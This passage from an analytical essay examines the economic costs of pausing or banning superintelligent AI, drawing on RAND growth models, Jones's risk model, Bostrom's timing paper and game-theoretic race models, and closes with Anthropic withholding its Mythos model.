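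A sudden stop would still hurt the economy for a time. Furman expects that if the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, the effects would roughly reverse, but faster. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) uses an estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. On that estimate, a $3 trillion fall in share prices would cut spending by about $80 billion, or roughly a quarter of a per cent of GDP. Chinn doesn't expect this alone to make the economy shrink, but warns that a disorderly fall in markets could do more damage. According to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026), the forecasting firm Capital Economics also expects slower growth without a recession, provided demand for AI services stays firm. A ban that allowed companies to keep selling their current systems would be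 more likely to meet that condition than one that shut those systems down.

### Income from systems that do not exist yet

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). A ban on new models would not necessarily destroy most of the company's income within a year, because customers switch to the newest model when one is available. If every developer had to stop at the same time, customers would have nothing newer to switch to, and most would presumably keep using the models they had.

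Anthropic would still make less profit, because rivals could catch up if it stopped developing more advanced models, and competition would push prices down. Price cuts and discounts already took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. But its customers would gain from lower prices, so the country as a whole would lose less than Anthropic would.

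Investors have paid for much more than the present business. Parekh values Anthropic and OpenAI at about $1.2 trillion each, or around fifteen times Anthropic's annual sales of $81 billion. Anthropic has also signed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. Its current sales could not cover such bills for long. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to have AI systems develop their own successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

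A ban that also bound those rivals would remove that threat, but it would eliminate the expected income too, which makes up far more of AI companies' value than their earnings so far. Calculating that loss requires an estimate of what the unbuilt systems would do for the economy.

### Sytsma's two worlds

The most explicit attempt to answer this question is *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for RAND, an American research organisation. It compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI can do any work a person can, without supervision, and companies can make as many copies of it as their computers will run.

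Both begin with a standard equation for what an economy produces:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Y is output, K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, L is the number of workers, and A is the level of technology, which makes each worker more productive. Doubling only the number of workers raises output by about 57%. In Tool World, L includes only people, and its growth slows from 0.7% a year in 2025 to 0.5% in 2045.

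In Agent World, L becomes the number of people plus the number of AI agents, each counted as one to ten people. The number of agents depends on how much computing equipment the country owns and how many agents each unit can run. Agents produce more output, the country spends a fixed share of that output on computers, and the computers run more agents. Computing gets 15% cheaper every year. From some year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper computing also increases the number of agents each unit can run, which is Sytsma's simplified way of representing AI that helps build more AI.

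Technology improves through research, and each discovery makes the next one harder to find. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI agents also work as researchers, and each does as much research as one to twenty people.

Nobody knows the right values for many of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 with the model, each using a different random combination of values.

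| | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year | Mean size in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy in 2045 is 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. In about 2% of the runs it is slightly smaller, because agents are scarce and not much better than people.

### A few extreme runs

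The figure of 3.55 overstates the gap in a typical run. At the median growth rates of 4.6% for Agent World and 2.0% for Tool World, Agent World's income after twenty years is (1.046 ÷ 1.020)^20, or about 1.65, times Tool World's. A 65% difference in income is still very large, but it is much smaller than the 255% difference that a ratio of 3.55 implies.

The average is so much higher because growth compounds, which gives a few very fast-growing runs enormous economies by the end. For example, if nine runs finished 1.65 times as large and one finished about 20.7 times as large, the average would be 3.55. In some of Sytsma's runs, Agent World ended several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World, which Sytsma calls potentially implausible.

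The results vary so much mainly because they depend on quantities nobody has been able to observe. The most important is the number of agents a unit of computing can run, for which Sytsma's highest value is a thousand times the lowest. The next most important are the share of national output that goes into computing, which ranges from 0.3% to 10%, and the agents' skill at research. Sytsma calls the numbers for how many agents the computers can run and how productive the agents are "highly speculative", and those for self-replication "pure speculation".

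These guesses could be too low as well as too high. Sytsma cites an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. A computer running at that speed for a person's normal working hours would use roughly a quarter of a petaflop-day (a standard unit of computing work) each day. The most optimistic value in the simulations is 100 petaflop-days for one agent. If the brain is a fair guide, agents could come to need much less computing than in any of the 1,000 runs.

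Other modeling choices make the gap between the worlds too wide. Sytsma cites studies in which AI tools raised productivity by 14% to 60% in various jobs, but in Tool World only researchers get this direct help. If tools made ordinary workers 10% more productive, output would rise by about 6%, twice the total benefit that Tool World gets from AI by 2045. In Agent World, there is no electricity shortage or political backlash, and agents can do every job as well as a person.

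Sytsma acknowledges that real economies already fall between the two worlds, since companies use some AI as a tool and let some act with a degree of independence. A country that banned superintelligence would keep any agents below the limit, so it would not return to Tool World and would forgo only part of the difference between 2.0% and 5.8%.

It is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from agents doing research. In runs where agents make up at least 90% of researchers by 2045, annual growth in Agent World is by then at least 25 percentage points higher than in Tool World, but the advantage is marginal where they make up less than a quarter. Sytsma infers that a country that only partly adopts agents may get only a fraction of the benefit. But agents are also cheap and plentiful everywhere in the runs with the most AI researchers, so those runs would grow fastest anyway. A government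 that had cheap agents but kept them out of some kinds of research might still do well.

### The value of agents that people can control

Sytsma assumes that developers have solved the problem of control, so the agents in Agent World do what people want, cause no disasters, and never need shutting down. Sytsma also assumes that people receive the benefit of what the agents produce, but notes that this assumption could fail if the agents developed interests of their own.

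The 3.8 points of extra growth are therefore the value of controllable agents. Someone who cites them as what a country would lose by banning uncontrollable systems is assuming that those systems would have been safe. A ban would still sacrifice this growth to the extent that its terms also blocked systems people could have controlled. Whether a gain of this size could justify some risk of extinction is a separate question, which the economist Charles Jones has modelled.

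### How much would make up for the loss?

Sytsma also calculates how large the other benefits of Tool World, such as greater safety, would have to be for a government to prefer it. Sytsma first discounts each run's yearly output to 2025 at 8% a year, so that a dollar of output in 2045 counts for about 21 cents, and then adds up the years.

The next step accounts for the government's dislike of risk. A moderately cautious person might be just as happy with a guaranteed 173 as with an even chance of 100 or 300, which averages 200. For each world, Sytsma finds the guaranteed sum that would be worth as much as the whole spread of outcomes, then calculates the percentage by which Tool World's output would have to rise to make the two sums equal.

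A government that barely minds risk would need a rise of 23%, worth 2.8 times the country's GDP in 2025. A very cautious one would need 10%, or 1.2 times GDP, because it gives little weight to the few runs with very large gains. These multiples of GDP are single sums for the whole period to 2045, equivalent to between 10% and 23% of output each year, whereas Britain gave up 1.8%.

Sytsma nevertheless calls the threshold relatively modest, since preventing a catastrophe could be worth far more than one or two years' GDP. The threshold is this low partly because the 8% discount rate is high for a public decision and the calculation stops in 2045, when the gap between the scenarios is growing fastest. When Sytsma assumes that the difference in growth continues after 2045, the threshold rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

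### Delay and permanent loss

Those sums are what a country would lose by having no agents at all until 2045. It would lose less if it waited only a few years before adopting them. Suppose an economy would grow by 4.6% a year with agents and 2.0% without them, and that it pauses for five years before adopting them. From then on, it would stay about 12% smaller than if it had never paused, and would reach each level of income nearly three years late. If it never adopted them, it would be 39% smaller after twenty years and 63% smaller after forty.

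The country might also make up some of the lost time. In Sytsma's model, computers get cheaper every year whether or not anyone runs agents on them, so a country that started late could begin with more agents than an earlier starter had at first.

Sytsma estimates the value of bringing forward by one year the date when agents can begin to replicate themselves. At an 8% discount rate, the median estimate is 60% of a year's GDP, or about 5% for each month gained, which is $1.4 trillion a month for the United States. For the full year, the range is very wide, from 20% of GDP at the fifth percentile to 380% at the ninety-fifth.

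The method overstates the value of agents, though, because it includes growth that would have happened without them. Sytsma moves the whole economy forward a year, so that the country gets 2031's output in 2030, and counts the entire increase. For an economy growing by an ordinary 2% a year without agents, the same formula gives about 20% of GDP. That is roughly a third of the median figure, so a year's delay in getting agents would cost closer to 40% of GDP.

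Sytsma then divides 1.2 times GDP by 5% a month and concludes that safety measures that cause a delay of more than about 24 months would cost more than the benefits needed to justify Tool World. That would make waiting two years as costly as going without agents for twenty, which can't be right, because a country that waits two years still has agents for the other eighteen. The mistake comes from dividing the valuation of a government so cautious that it largely ignores the best outcomes (1.2) by a monthly median that includes ordinary growth (5%). For a government that barely minds risk, the valuation is 2.8 and the same division gives 56 months.

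A pause of a few years would be expensive if agents were about to transform the economy, but it would cost much less than a permanent ban. People who argue about forgoing AI often treat the loss as permanent, but many proposals would lift the limit once developers could show that their systems were safe. A pause with no agreed way to end it could still become permanent in practice.

### If adoption is slow

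Other economists expect far smaller gains. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points a year to growth over a decade, leaving the economy 1.0% to 1.6% larger than it would be without AI. Sytsma compares this annual figure with the 0.2 points in Tool World. Acemoglu multiplied the share of all work that AI could profitably take over within ten years, which he estimated at about 5%, by the average cost saving.

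The figure is low because of the 5% share, which Acemoglu based on what AI could do at the time. Systems have become much more capable since, so the true share is probably higher. The method also leaves out AI that does research or builds more AI, so it cannot produce an outcome like Agent World. The figure is best read as an estimate of the income from fairly limited tools, which a ban on superintelligence would leave in place.

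In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but doubt that its effects will arrive as fast. They argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but, in their view, "normal". Sytsma's RAND paper, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), makes a similar comparison and notes that both technologies took time to have their full effect.

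If companies are slow to adopt new AI, a pause would cost little at first. Suppose companies need eight years to reorganise their work around a generation of AI, and a pause begins two years after it appears. They could keep improving their work for six more years with systems they already own. A newer generation would have added only a little in those years, because companies would have been just as slow to adopt it. The cost would rise as companies ran out of improvements to make with their existing systems.

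The sales figures suggest that adoption isn't always slow, since Anthropic's customers move to new models within months. But replacing one model with another takes much less effort than redesigning a company. More capable systems might also be easier to adopt, because an agent that can do an entire job may require less reorganisation than a tool that helps with a third of it. The economist Alex Imas and co-authors distinguish AI that is competent at individual tasks from AI that can coordinate work within a firm, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). The claim that adoption is slow fits the first kind better. If AI could manage the reorganisation itself, the delay might largely disappear, and a country would lose much more by forgoing it.

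Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does work that is easy to check, such as a mathematical proof, and how well it does open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. This matters for Agent World, where much of the benefit depends on agents that can do every kind of research. However, the evidence is about 2026, and Sytsma's runs continue to 2045.

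Kapoor and colleagues do not argue for a pause. They criticize people who rely on slowing AI down to keep society safe, and they want governments and companies to remove the obstacles to adoption. If adoption sped up as a result, each year of a pause would cost more. A country could still, for a while, pause more advanced systems and improve its use of existing AI.

### Who would bear the loss

Investors would lose first, because the value of Anthropic and OpenAI depends mainly on future systems, and a credible permanent ban could destroy much of it in a day. Chip makers and data-centre companies would lose the orders that Anthropic has promised them. Capital Economics expects economies that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, to suffer more than the United States from a fall in AI investment. Adding these losses to the growth that Sytsma estimates would be double counting,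 because share prices already reflect the profits investors expect from that growth. But the losses would be sudden, which would give companies a stronger reason to lobby against a ban.

Workers might well gain from a ban, even if the economy as a whole lost. In July 2026 hundreds of economists called for immediate action on AI's economic effects, including the risk that it will displace workers, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Sytsma doesn't model wages, but the equation for Agent World shows how they could fall. Labour receives 65% of all income, and people share that with the agents' owners. Suppose Tool World's income is 100, so that workers earn 65, and Agent World's is 355, with agents doing four-fifths of the work. People in Agent World would then earn a fifth of labour's share, or about 46. Wages would be nearly 30% lower than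 in Tool World, even though total income was more than three times as high. The owners of the machines and agents would receive the other 309, and whether workers were better off would depend on how much of that they received as owners or the government taxed.

Delay could harm patients more than the economy, because an economy can reach the same income three years late, but someone who dies before a treatment arrives gets nothing from it. AI might speed up drug discovery considerably. Kapoor and colleagues point out that clinical trials would still take years, so a three-year pause in AI would not necessarily delay new drugs by three years. Some of the benefit may not require the most advanced systems. Sytsma cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who argues that controllable tools could bring great advances in health care, and contrasts this with the independent researcher Gwern Branwen's view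 that agents will outperform tools at almost everything.

The effect on poorer countries is the hardest to estimate. Sytsma used American data and intended the results for advanced economies. Countries with few doctors, engineers or teachers could benefit more than rich ones from cheap expertise. They also have little of the share wealth or construction work that makes up much of AI's present value in the United States. Existing systems can supply some of that expertise and would probably keep getting cheaper under a ban. But countries that export goods and services made with cheap labour could lose those markets to AI agents. Most poorer countries would have little say in whether a ban happened, since it would mainly bind the United States and China.

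## Does a larger gain make it rational to build a dangerous system?

Sytsma's estimate that AI agents would add 3.8 percentage points a year to growth assumes that people can control them. A government that doubted that assumption would have to decide how much danger to accept for the extra income. The economist Charles Jones has worked out an answer for the simplest case, in which one decision-maker acts for everybody and has no rival.

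### When to stop

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it chooses. In each year of use, consumption (what people spend on goods and services) grows at a rate g, and there is a probability d that the AI kills everyone. If the society survives, it switches the AI off and keeps the higher consumption permanently.

To weigh lives against income, Jones uses an estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an American. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The expected loss of life from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to six times d, and the society should continue as long as the gain, g, is larger. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to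 them. The best time to stop is when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches g/d.

This rule does not depend on the size of the population. Extinction is a greater loss if more people are alive, but more people also enjoy the extra income. The length of the future does not matter either, for the same reason.

Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, a figure Jones made up for illustration. At first, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so the expected loss from running the AI for another year is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so the society should go ahead. It should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12% from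 the start, and the society should never switch the AI on. If the gain were Sytsma's 3.8%, any yearly risk above about 0.6% would be too high.

How soon the value of life reaches ten depends on gamma, the number economists use to describe how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as a person gets richer. When gamma is 1, known as log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

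| | Gamma = 1 | Gamma = 2 | Gamma = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of years to run the AI | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Consumption at the end (start = 1) | 54.6 | 1.57 | 1.27 |
| Chance of extinction along the way | 33% | 4% | 2% |

With log utility, the value of a year of life rises by one each time consumption grows about 2.7-fold. Going from six to ten therefore requires consumption to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. With gamma at 2, the value of a year of life is 7y − 1, where y is consumption relative to today's. It reaches ten when y is 11/7, or 1.57, which takes four and a half years.

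### Why extra income justifies so little risk

In Jones's model, the size of the gain from AI, on which the economic objection relies, matters much less than gamma, which sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. With gamma at 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/y, where y is consumption as a multiple of the average American's today and death counts as zero. An average American today therefore has a wellbeing of 6, and nobody can get above 7, however rich they become. Extinction would take away six times as much wellbeing as unlimited wealth could add.

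Doubling AI's contribution to growth from 10% to 20% a year would raise the total risk worth taking from 4.4% to 5.3%. With log utility, the same change would raise it from 33% to 50%.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which all the danger comes when people first use the AI. If gamma is 2, an AI that immediately made consumption infinite would be worth a one-in-seven chance of extinction, compared with staying at today's standard of living forever. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of that benefit anyway, on Jones's assumptions about how much the future counts, so the highest risk worth taking is half of one in seven, or 7.1%. For an AI that raises growth to 10% a year, the limit is 4.9%, so even an infinite gain in income makes only a small difference to the risk worth taking.

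With log utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of gamma above 1. The 40-year result is also hard to accept as a description of what people want, because it implies that a person on an average American income would accept a one-in-three chance of everyone dying, themselves included, to become 55 times richer.

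Poorer people have more reason to gamble, because extra income is worth more to them. With gamma at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average should refuse any risk above about 0.8%. If a poorer country acted on this calculation and lost control of its AI, people in richer countries would die too, although most of them would have refused the gamble.

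### Longer lives

The extinction risk worth taking is much higher if AI also improves medicine. In Jones's example, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With growth at 10%, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% if gamma is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if gamma is 3. Extra income adds less and less to wellbeing, but extra years of life don't have that limit, and people can weigh them directly against the chance of losing their lives to AI. Because Jones discounts the future, doubling life expectancy adds only about a third to the total value at stake, but that increase alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction.

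Jones finds that giving more weight to future generations makes people more cautious about extinction only if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. In that case, lowering the rate at which society discounts the future reduces the extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result assumes that what matters is the total number of years lived, a view many people reject. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse.

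The economic objection is therefore stronger when it is about medicine than about money. No weapons programme offered its country a longer life expectancy. But longer lives count in favour of a dangerous system only if safer systems could not provide them, and Jones's model has just one kind of AI, so it does not compare the two.

### Waiting for a safer launch

In Jones's model, society cannot reduce the risk, but a real government could wait while researchers make the system safer. Houlden (2024) added this option in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of Jones's model, and found, after correcting an error in the code, that pausing was the best choice for some values of the inputs.

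The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people worry about superintelligence, gives the most detailed analysis of whether to wait before building it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

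People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a controlled superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. An immediate launch would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives a life expectancy of about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the chance of it killing everyone would have to be below 33%.

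In Bostrom's model, waiting is often better than launching superintelligence at once, but the best time to launch can still carry a large risk of extinction. The model assumes that people have a 2.5% chance of dying from other causes in each year of delay. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, his formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of research would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of the population would die during that year when an immediate launch would have saved them. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* put the wait at 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, and eight months if it starts at 20%.

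This conclusion depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life now. Suppose safety research makes no progress. Without discounting, an immediate launch is the best choice even at a 95% risk of extinction. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the best choice at a 50% risk is never to launch.

Bostrom also points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He adjusts for this using a health economics estimate of how much less people value extra years as their lives get longer, and finds that the best waiting times increase only somewhat. But people in health studies have ordinary lifespans in mind, and nobody knows how much they would risk to live for 1,400 years instead of 400.

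The paper's largest omission is everyone who has not yet been born. Bostrom leaves them out deliberately and says that a full judgement would have to include them. In 2003 he argued that, if future people count, even a very long delay could be worthwhile because it might make extinction less likely. The 2026 paper is therefore best read as an account of what is in the interest of people alive today. Those people's interests also differ from one another, because an old or sick person has much less time to wait than a healthy young one.

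Bostrom advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers will learn most about safety when they have the finished system to study. This assumes that they can contain the system during the pause. He also lists many ways a pause could do harm, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming permanent by default.

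Better medicine developed without superintelligence would make a long delay much less harmful. Bostrom gives the example of treatments that reduced the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait for superintelligence would then carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now.

### A rival, and income along the way

In all these models, nobody else can build the system while the decision-maker waits. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), analyses a game between two countries. Both want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. In each round, a country chooses between a cautious pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk.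 Eventually one of them builds AGI, and the game ends. Until then, both earn returns from the AI they have already developed.

The game has the following quantities. The example values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Value of AGI to the country that builds it first | 100 |
| B | Value of AGI to the other country | 40 |
| c | Harm to each country when AGI arrives, if either accelerated | 20 |
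| x | Chance that a cautious country wins against an accelerating one | 0.3 |
| p | Chance that nobody builds AGI in a given round | 0.8 |
| C | Interim return to each country in a round when both are cautious | 5 |
| F | Interim return to a country that accelerates while the other is cautious | 8 |

Mutual caution is stable if neither country would do better by accelerating alone, which is the case when

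((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

The left-hand side is about AGI itself. If both countries are cautious, each has a 50% chance of winning. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 70%. Winning is worth 60 more than losing, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 12. But acceleration causes harm of 20, so the net effect is −8. On average, AGI arrives in one round out of five and the other four bring interim returns, so the formula divides −8 by four to get −2.

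A weapons programme earns nothing before it is finished, so C and F are both zero. The condition holds because −2 is less than 0, and both countries remain cautious. The AI industry's returns of 5 and 8 make the right-hand side −3. Since −2 is not less than −3, the condition fails, and each country would do better by accelerating.

This is a precise version of the economic objection. The prize and the danger are the same in both cases, but the income from unfinished AI is enough to make caution unstable. So two countries that could show restraint with a weapon might not with an equally dangerous technology that makes money during development.

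The formula also limits the objection, because only the difference between C and F matters, not the total income from AI. Caution would be as stable as it is for the bomb if AI earned 500 a round at either pace, but it would fail if AI earned 500 at the cautious pace and 503 at the faster one. People who argue that no country will hold back therefore need to know how much extra a country would earn by moving faster than its rival, rather than AI companies' total revenue.

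That figure could well be large, because customers switch to better models within months. It could also be negative for a while, if the faster country spent more on extra chips than it earned from extra sales. In the example, a government or treaty could make caution stable again by reducing F from 8 to just under 7. A charge of slightly more than 1 per round on accelerated development would do this.

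Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, since the returns earned before it arrives then matter more. This holds if the cautious pace earns more during that time. In the example the faster pace earns more, so a lower chance of AGI makes cooperation harder. Caution becomes stable again if the chance per round rises from 20% to 30%, because the danger then outweighs the extra income from racing. Under these assumptions, countries have the strongest economic reason to race when the danger still seems remote.

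So far, each country has kept to one pace whatever its rival did. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that retaliate, so that if either accelerates, both do so from then on. Over the whole game, a country in the example can expect 90 if both stay cautious and 94 if it accelerates and its rival never reacts. If the rival starts to accelerate one round later, and each then earns 5 per round, the country that accelerated first can expect only about 75. The threat of retaliation is therefore enough to keep both countries cautious despite the interim returns, but only if each can quickly find out what the other is doing.

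Economic motives do not always favour racing, either. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China. The two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but in a single round they sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse in this model, so the stabilising effect of retaliation depends on how the game is modelled. Cooperation may become possible when the model includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

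### How bad does losing control have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel et al.) leaves out interim returns and calculates how bad losing control would have to be for self-interested countries to pause. In its model, each of two countries either races or pauses to make its system safe. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both countries suffer a catastrophe (the safety level, s, is 0.85). A country that pauses can still win, and its system is always safe.

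The paper sets the value of a safe win at 1. Suppose that losing to a rival is worth nothing (the winner's advantage, W, is 1), that the countries are equally capable, and that the outcome depends mostly on speed (the uncertainty, sigma, is 0.1). If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, for an expected gain of 0.5. A country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%, but also creates a 12% chance of catastrophe. Its expected gain is about 0.69 minus 12% of the harm from losing control. This falls below 0.5 when that harm is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win, so each country would then pause if the other did.

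Pausing while the other country races is much harder to justify. If both race, a country has a 42.5% chance of a safe win, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If it pauses alone, its chance of a safe win falls to 18%, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to 12%, because the rival will probably win. A country would pause alone only if it considered losing control at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, both countries would be willing to pause together, but neither would pause if it expected the other to race.

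These thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. If the losing country still received 30% of the value of a win, they would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the outcome depended less on speed, with sigma at 0.2 and the loser again receiving nothing, they would fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A clear leader makes an agreement harder to reach. Suppose one country has an 80% chance of winning when both move at the same pace. The leader would match a pause almost regardless of how bad losing control would be, but the follower would do so only if the loss were at least 3.1 times the value of a safe win, because pausing together would probably mean losing.

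Jones's numbers give a rough idea of how bad losing control might be compared with how good a safe win would be. With gamma at 2, extinction lowers wellbeing by 6 and unlimited wealth raises it by 1. If winning the race meant unlimited wealth and losing it meant life as it is now, losing control would be six times as bad as a safe win would be good. That ratio is well above 1.6 but below 8.9, so the two countries would pause together if each trusted the other to do so. But leaders may fear that losing the race would mean domination by a rival. If they thought domination would halve their people's wellbeing, from 6 to 3, a win would be 4 better than a loss, and extinction would be only 3 worse than a loss. The ratio would then be 0.75, and they would race. On these numbers, fear of the rival is a stronger reason to race than the hope of greater wealth.

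*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments are taking the harm from losing control more seriously, and cites open letters, opinion polls and the creation of official AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence about the thresholds, because a government can set up an institute without believing that losing control would be even as bad as winning would be good. The paper also treats each country as a single actor, though it acknowledges that a president facing an election every four years may care more about short-term results.

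### Is the race a problem of trust?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, so both break it and end up worse off than if both had kept it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

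Katzke and Futerman start from the usual argument for the United States to race, which is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival that was falling behind would have good reason to attack the data centres before anyone finished the system. Such an advantage would probably also require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop methods of control. And whoever controlled the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions as well as foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a country that expects such an advantage should also believe that the race is very dangerous.

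They illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 to each country if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table appears to swap the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will too. Even quite unreliable inspections could provide that much confidence. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the country would need to be at least 50% confident.

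The thresholds in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allow a similar calculation with less arbitrary payoffs. If losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good, each country needs to be about 48% confident that the other will pause. If it is six times as bad, 13% is enough. So Katzke and Futerman are right that greater danger reduces the need for perfect inspections. However, both countries have to recognise the danger, and a government that thought losing control was less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good would still be in a prisoner's dilemma or something close to it.

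Katzke and Futerman also describe how a country could sensibly build a system it considers dangerous. Suppose the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China controls the system. The United States should then build it, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese system to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if the system's danger and economic value stayed the same.

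Income plays almost no part in Katzke and Futerman's argument. They think that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and that the economy would not yet depend on it, the two features that Vaynman and Volpe associate with successful arms control. Both claims are plausible for a secret government project modelled on the Manhattan Project. They are less convincing for today's developers, who sell each generation of models to help pay for the next. Returns earned along the way could turn a trust problem back into a prisoner's dilemma, as they did in the RAND example, where caution was stable until moving faster earned more.

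### Slower development or none

In both the RAND game and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, one country still wins the race when both are cautious. In the RAND game, one of them eventually builds AGI without causing a catastrophe, and each has an expected payoff of 70. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, one country still wins when both pause, and always safely, although the paper calls this a moratorium. Both games therefore assign a payoff to developing AI more slowly, but neither includes the option of never building it.

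A promise never to build superintelligence would be harder to sustain than a pause, because both countries would give up the benefits of building it. The payoffs in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allow a rough estimate of how much harder. Suppose both countries have made this promise, and life without superintelligence is worth 0.2 to each of them, on a scale where losing the race is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1. A country that secretly broke the promise would have no competitor, so it would be sure to win if superintelligence was possible, but it would still have a 15% chance of losing control. It would keep its promise only if losing control were more than 4.3 times as bad as a safe win is good, compared with 1.6 times for a pause.

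This threshold falls as life without superintelligence improves. If companies could keep selling other kinds of AI, and that made life without superintelligence worth 0.5, the threshold for a country to keep its promise would be 2.3 times. So income from AI that both countries may keep makes the promise easier to honour, whereas extra income from moving faster made caution harder in the RAND game.

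## Have AI developers or governments yet given up income to limit dangerous systems?

During 2026, several companies and countries had to choose between caution and income. AI developers delayed models, restricted who could use them and paused parts of their research. This probably cost them little compared with their sales. No major developer or government has given up a whole class of AI system.

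### Anthropic's restricted model

In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The model could find security flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so they could fix their own systems first. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes Mythos as the first major language model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, whose developer delayed general release for fear of harm to society. Holding back GPT-2 cost OpenAI no sales because it had no commercial product in 2019, whereas Anthropic already had paying customers when it held back Mythos.

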